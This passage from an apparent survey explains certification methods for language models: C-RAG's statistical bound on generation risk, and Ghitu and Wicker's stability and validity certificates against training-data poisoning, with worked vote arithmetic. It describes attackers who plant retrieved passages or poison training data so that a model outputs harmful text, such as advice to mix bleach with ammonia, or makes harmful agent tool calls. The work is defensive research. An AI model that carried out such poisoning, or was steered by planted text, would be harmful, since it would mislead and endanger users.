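*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies a different quantity, called generation risk. Researchers choose a measure of error, such as the share of wrong answers, and calculate its average on a sample of questions. They then derive an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the average error for new questions from the same source.

A simple version of this idea uses Hoeffding's inequality. If r̂ is the error rate on n sample questions and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong, then the true error rate r satisfies

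$$r \le \hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, an observed error rate of 20% on 1,000 questions gives an upper limit of 23.9% on the true error rate. C-RAG uses a tighter inequality and also allows for a limited change in the mix of questions.

Unlike the proofs about passages or vectors, this guarantee concerns the quality of the answers, but it assumes that retrieval works as it did for the sample. If an attacker later plants a passage for every question, the error rate could rise from 20% to 90% without contradicting the 23.9% limit. C-RAG's limit is more useful for ordinary mistakes by a system with a trusted database. It could bound how often a company's internal assistant will be wrong next month, which certified accuracy can't do.

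### Ruling out a particular answer

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees against attackers who corrupt a model's training data. Stability means that no attack within the budget can change the generated text. Validity means that no such attack can make the model produce a particular harmful text.

The method builds on the one Levine and Feizi used for classifiers. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it can change only one vote per token.

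Suppose 100 models vote on the next word after "Clean the surface with bleach and". The votes are 46 for "water", 44 for "warm", 8 for "cold" and 2 for "ammonia", which would produce a toxic gas. Changing a single vote from "water" to "warm" creates a tie, so the method can't certify stability against even one changed training example. But the attacker needs far more votes to make "ammonia" win. It starts with 2 votes and has to catch up with both "water" and "warm". If the attacker takes x votes from "water" and y from "warm", then

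$$2 + x + y \ge 46 - x, \qquad 2 + x + y \ge 44 - y$$

The smallest total that satisfies both conditions is 29, even if ties go to the attacker. The word is therefore valid against 28 changed training examples, although it isn't stable against one changed example.

Longer texts are harder to certify because each token depends on the previous ones. A certificate for the tenth word doesn't help if an attacker can change the second word and, with it, the rest of the sentence. To certify a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker assume that its earlier words have already appeared and ask how many changes the attacker needs to produce the next one. They certified that agents would not make particular harmful tool calls when an attacker could modify up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability for sequences of eight tokens. Running many models for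 every token is slow, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

Certified accuracy requires something different from either guarantee, although all three rule out some set of responses.

| Guarantee | Responses that the attacker must be unable to cause |
|---|---|
| Stability | Anything other than the original response |
| Validity | Anything on a chosen list of harmful responses |
| A certificate that counts towards certified accuracy | Anything that the scorer marks as wrong |

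If the original answer is correct, stability is enough for the question to count towards certified accuracy, but stricter than necessary. Validity would be enough only if the list contained every wrong answer. For example, a proof that the system can't output "Mount Fuji" doesn't rule out "K2" or a refusal.

Validity is the more useful guarantee when a few identifiable outputs would cause most of the harm and many others are acceptable. An assistant can word cleaning advice in countless ways, so a proof that its text never changes would be very hard to get and of little value, while a proof that it never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia would be very valuable. Validity is similarly useful for an agent that could delete a customer's files. It works less well for a bank's telephone number, because every number except the right one is harmful and nobody can list in advance the ones a fraudster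 might use, so the bank needs a proof that the answer is correct.
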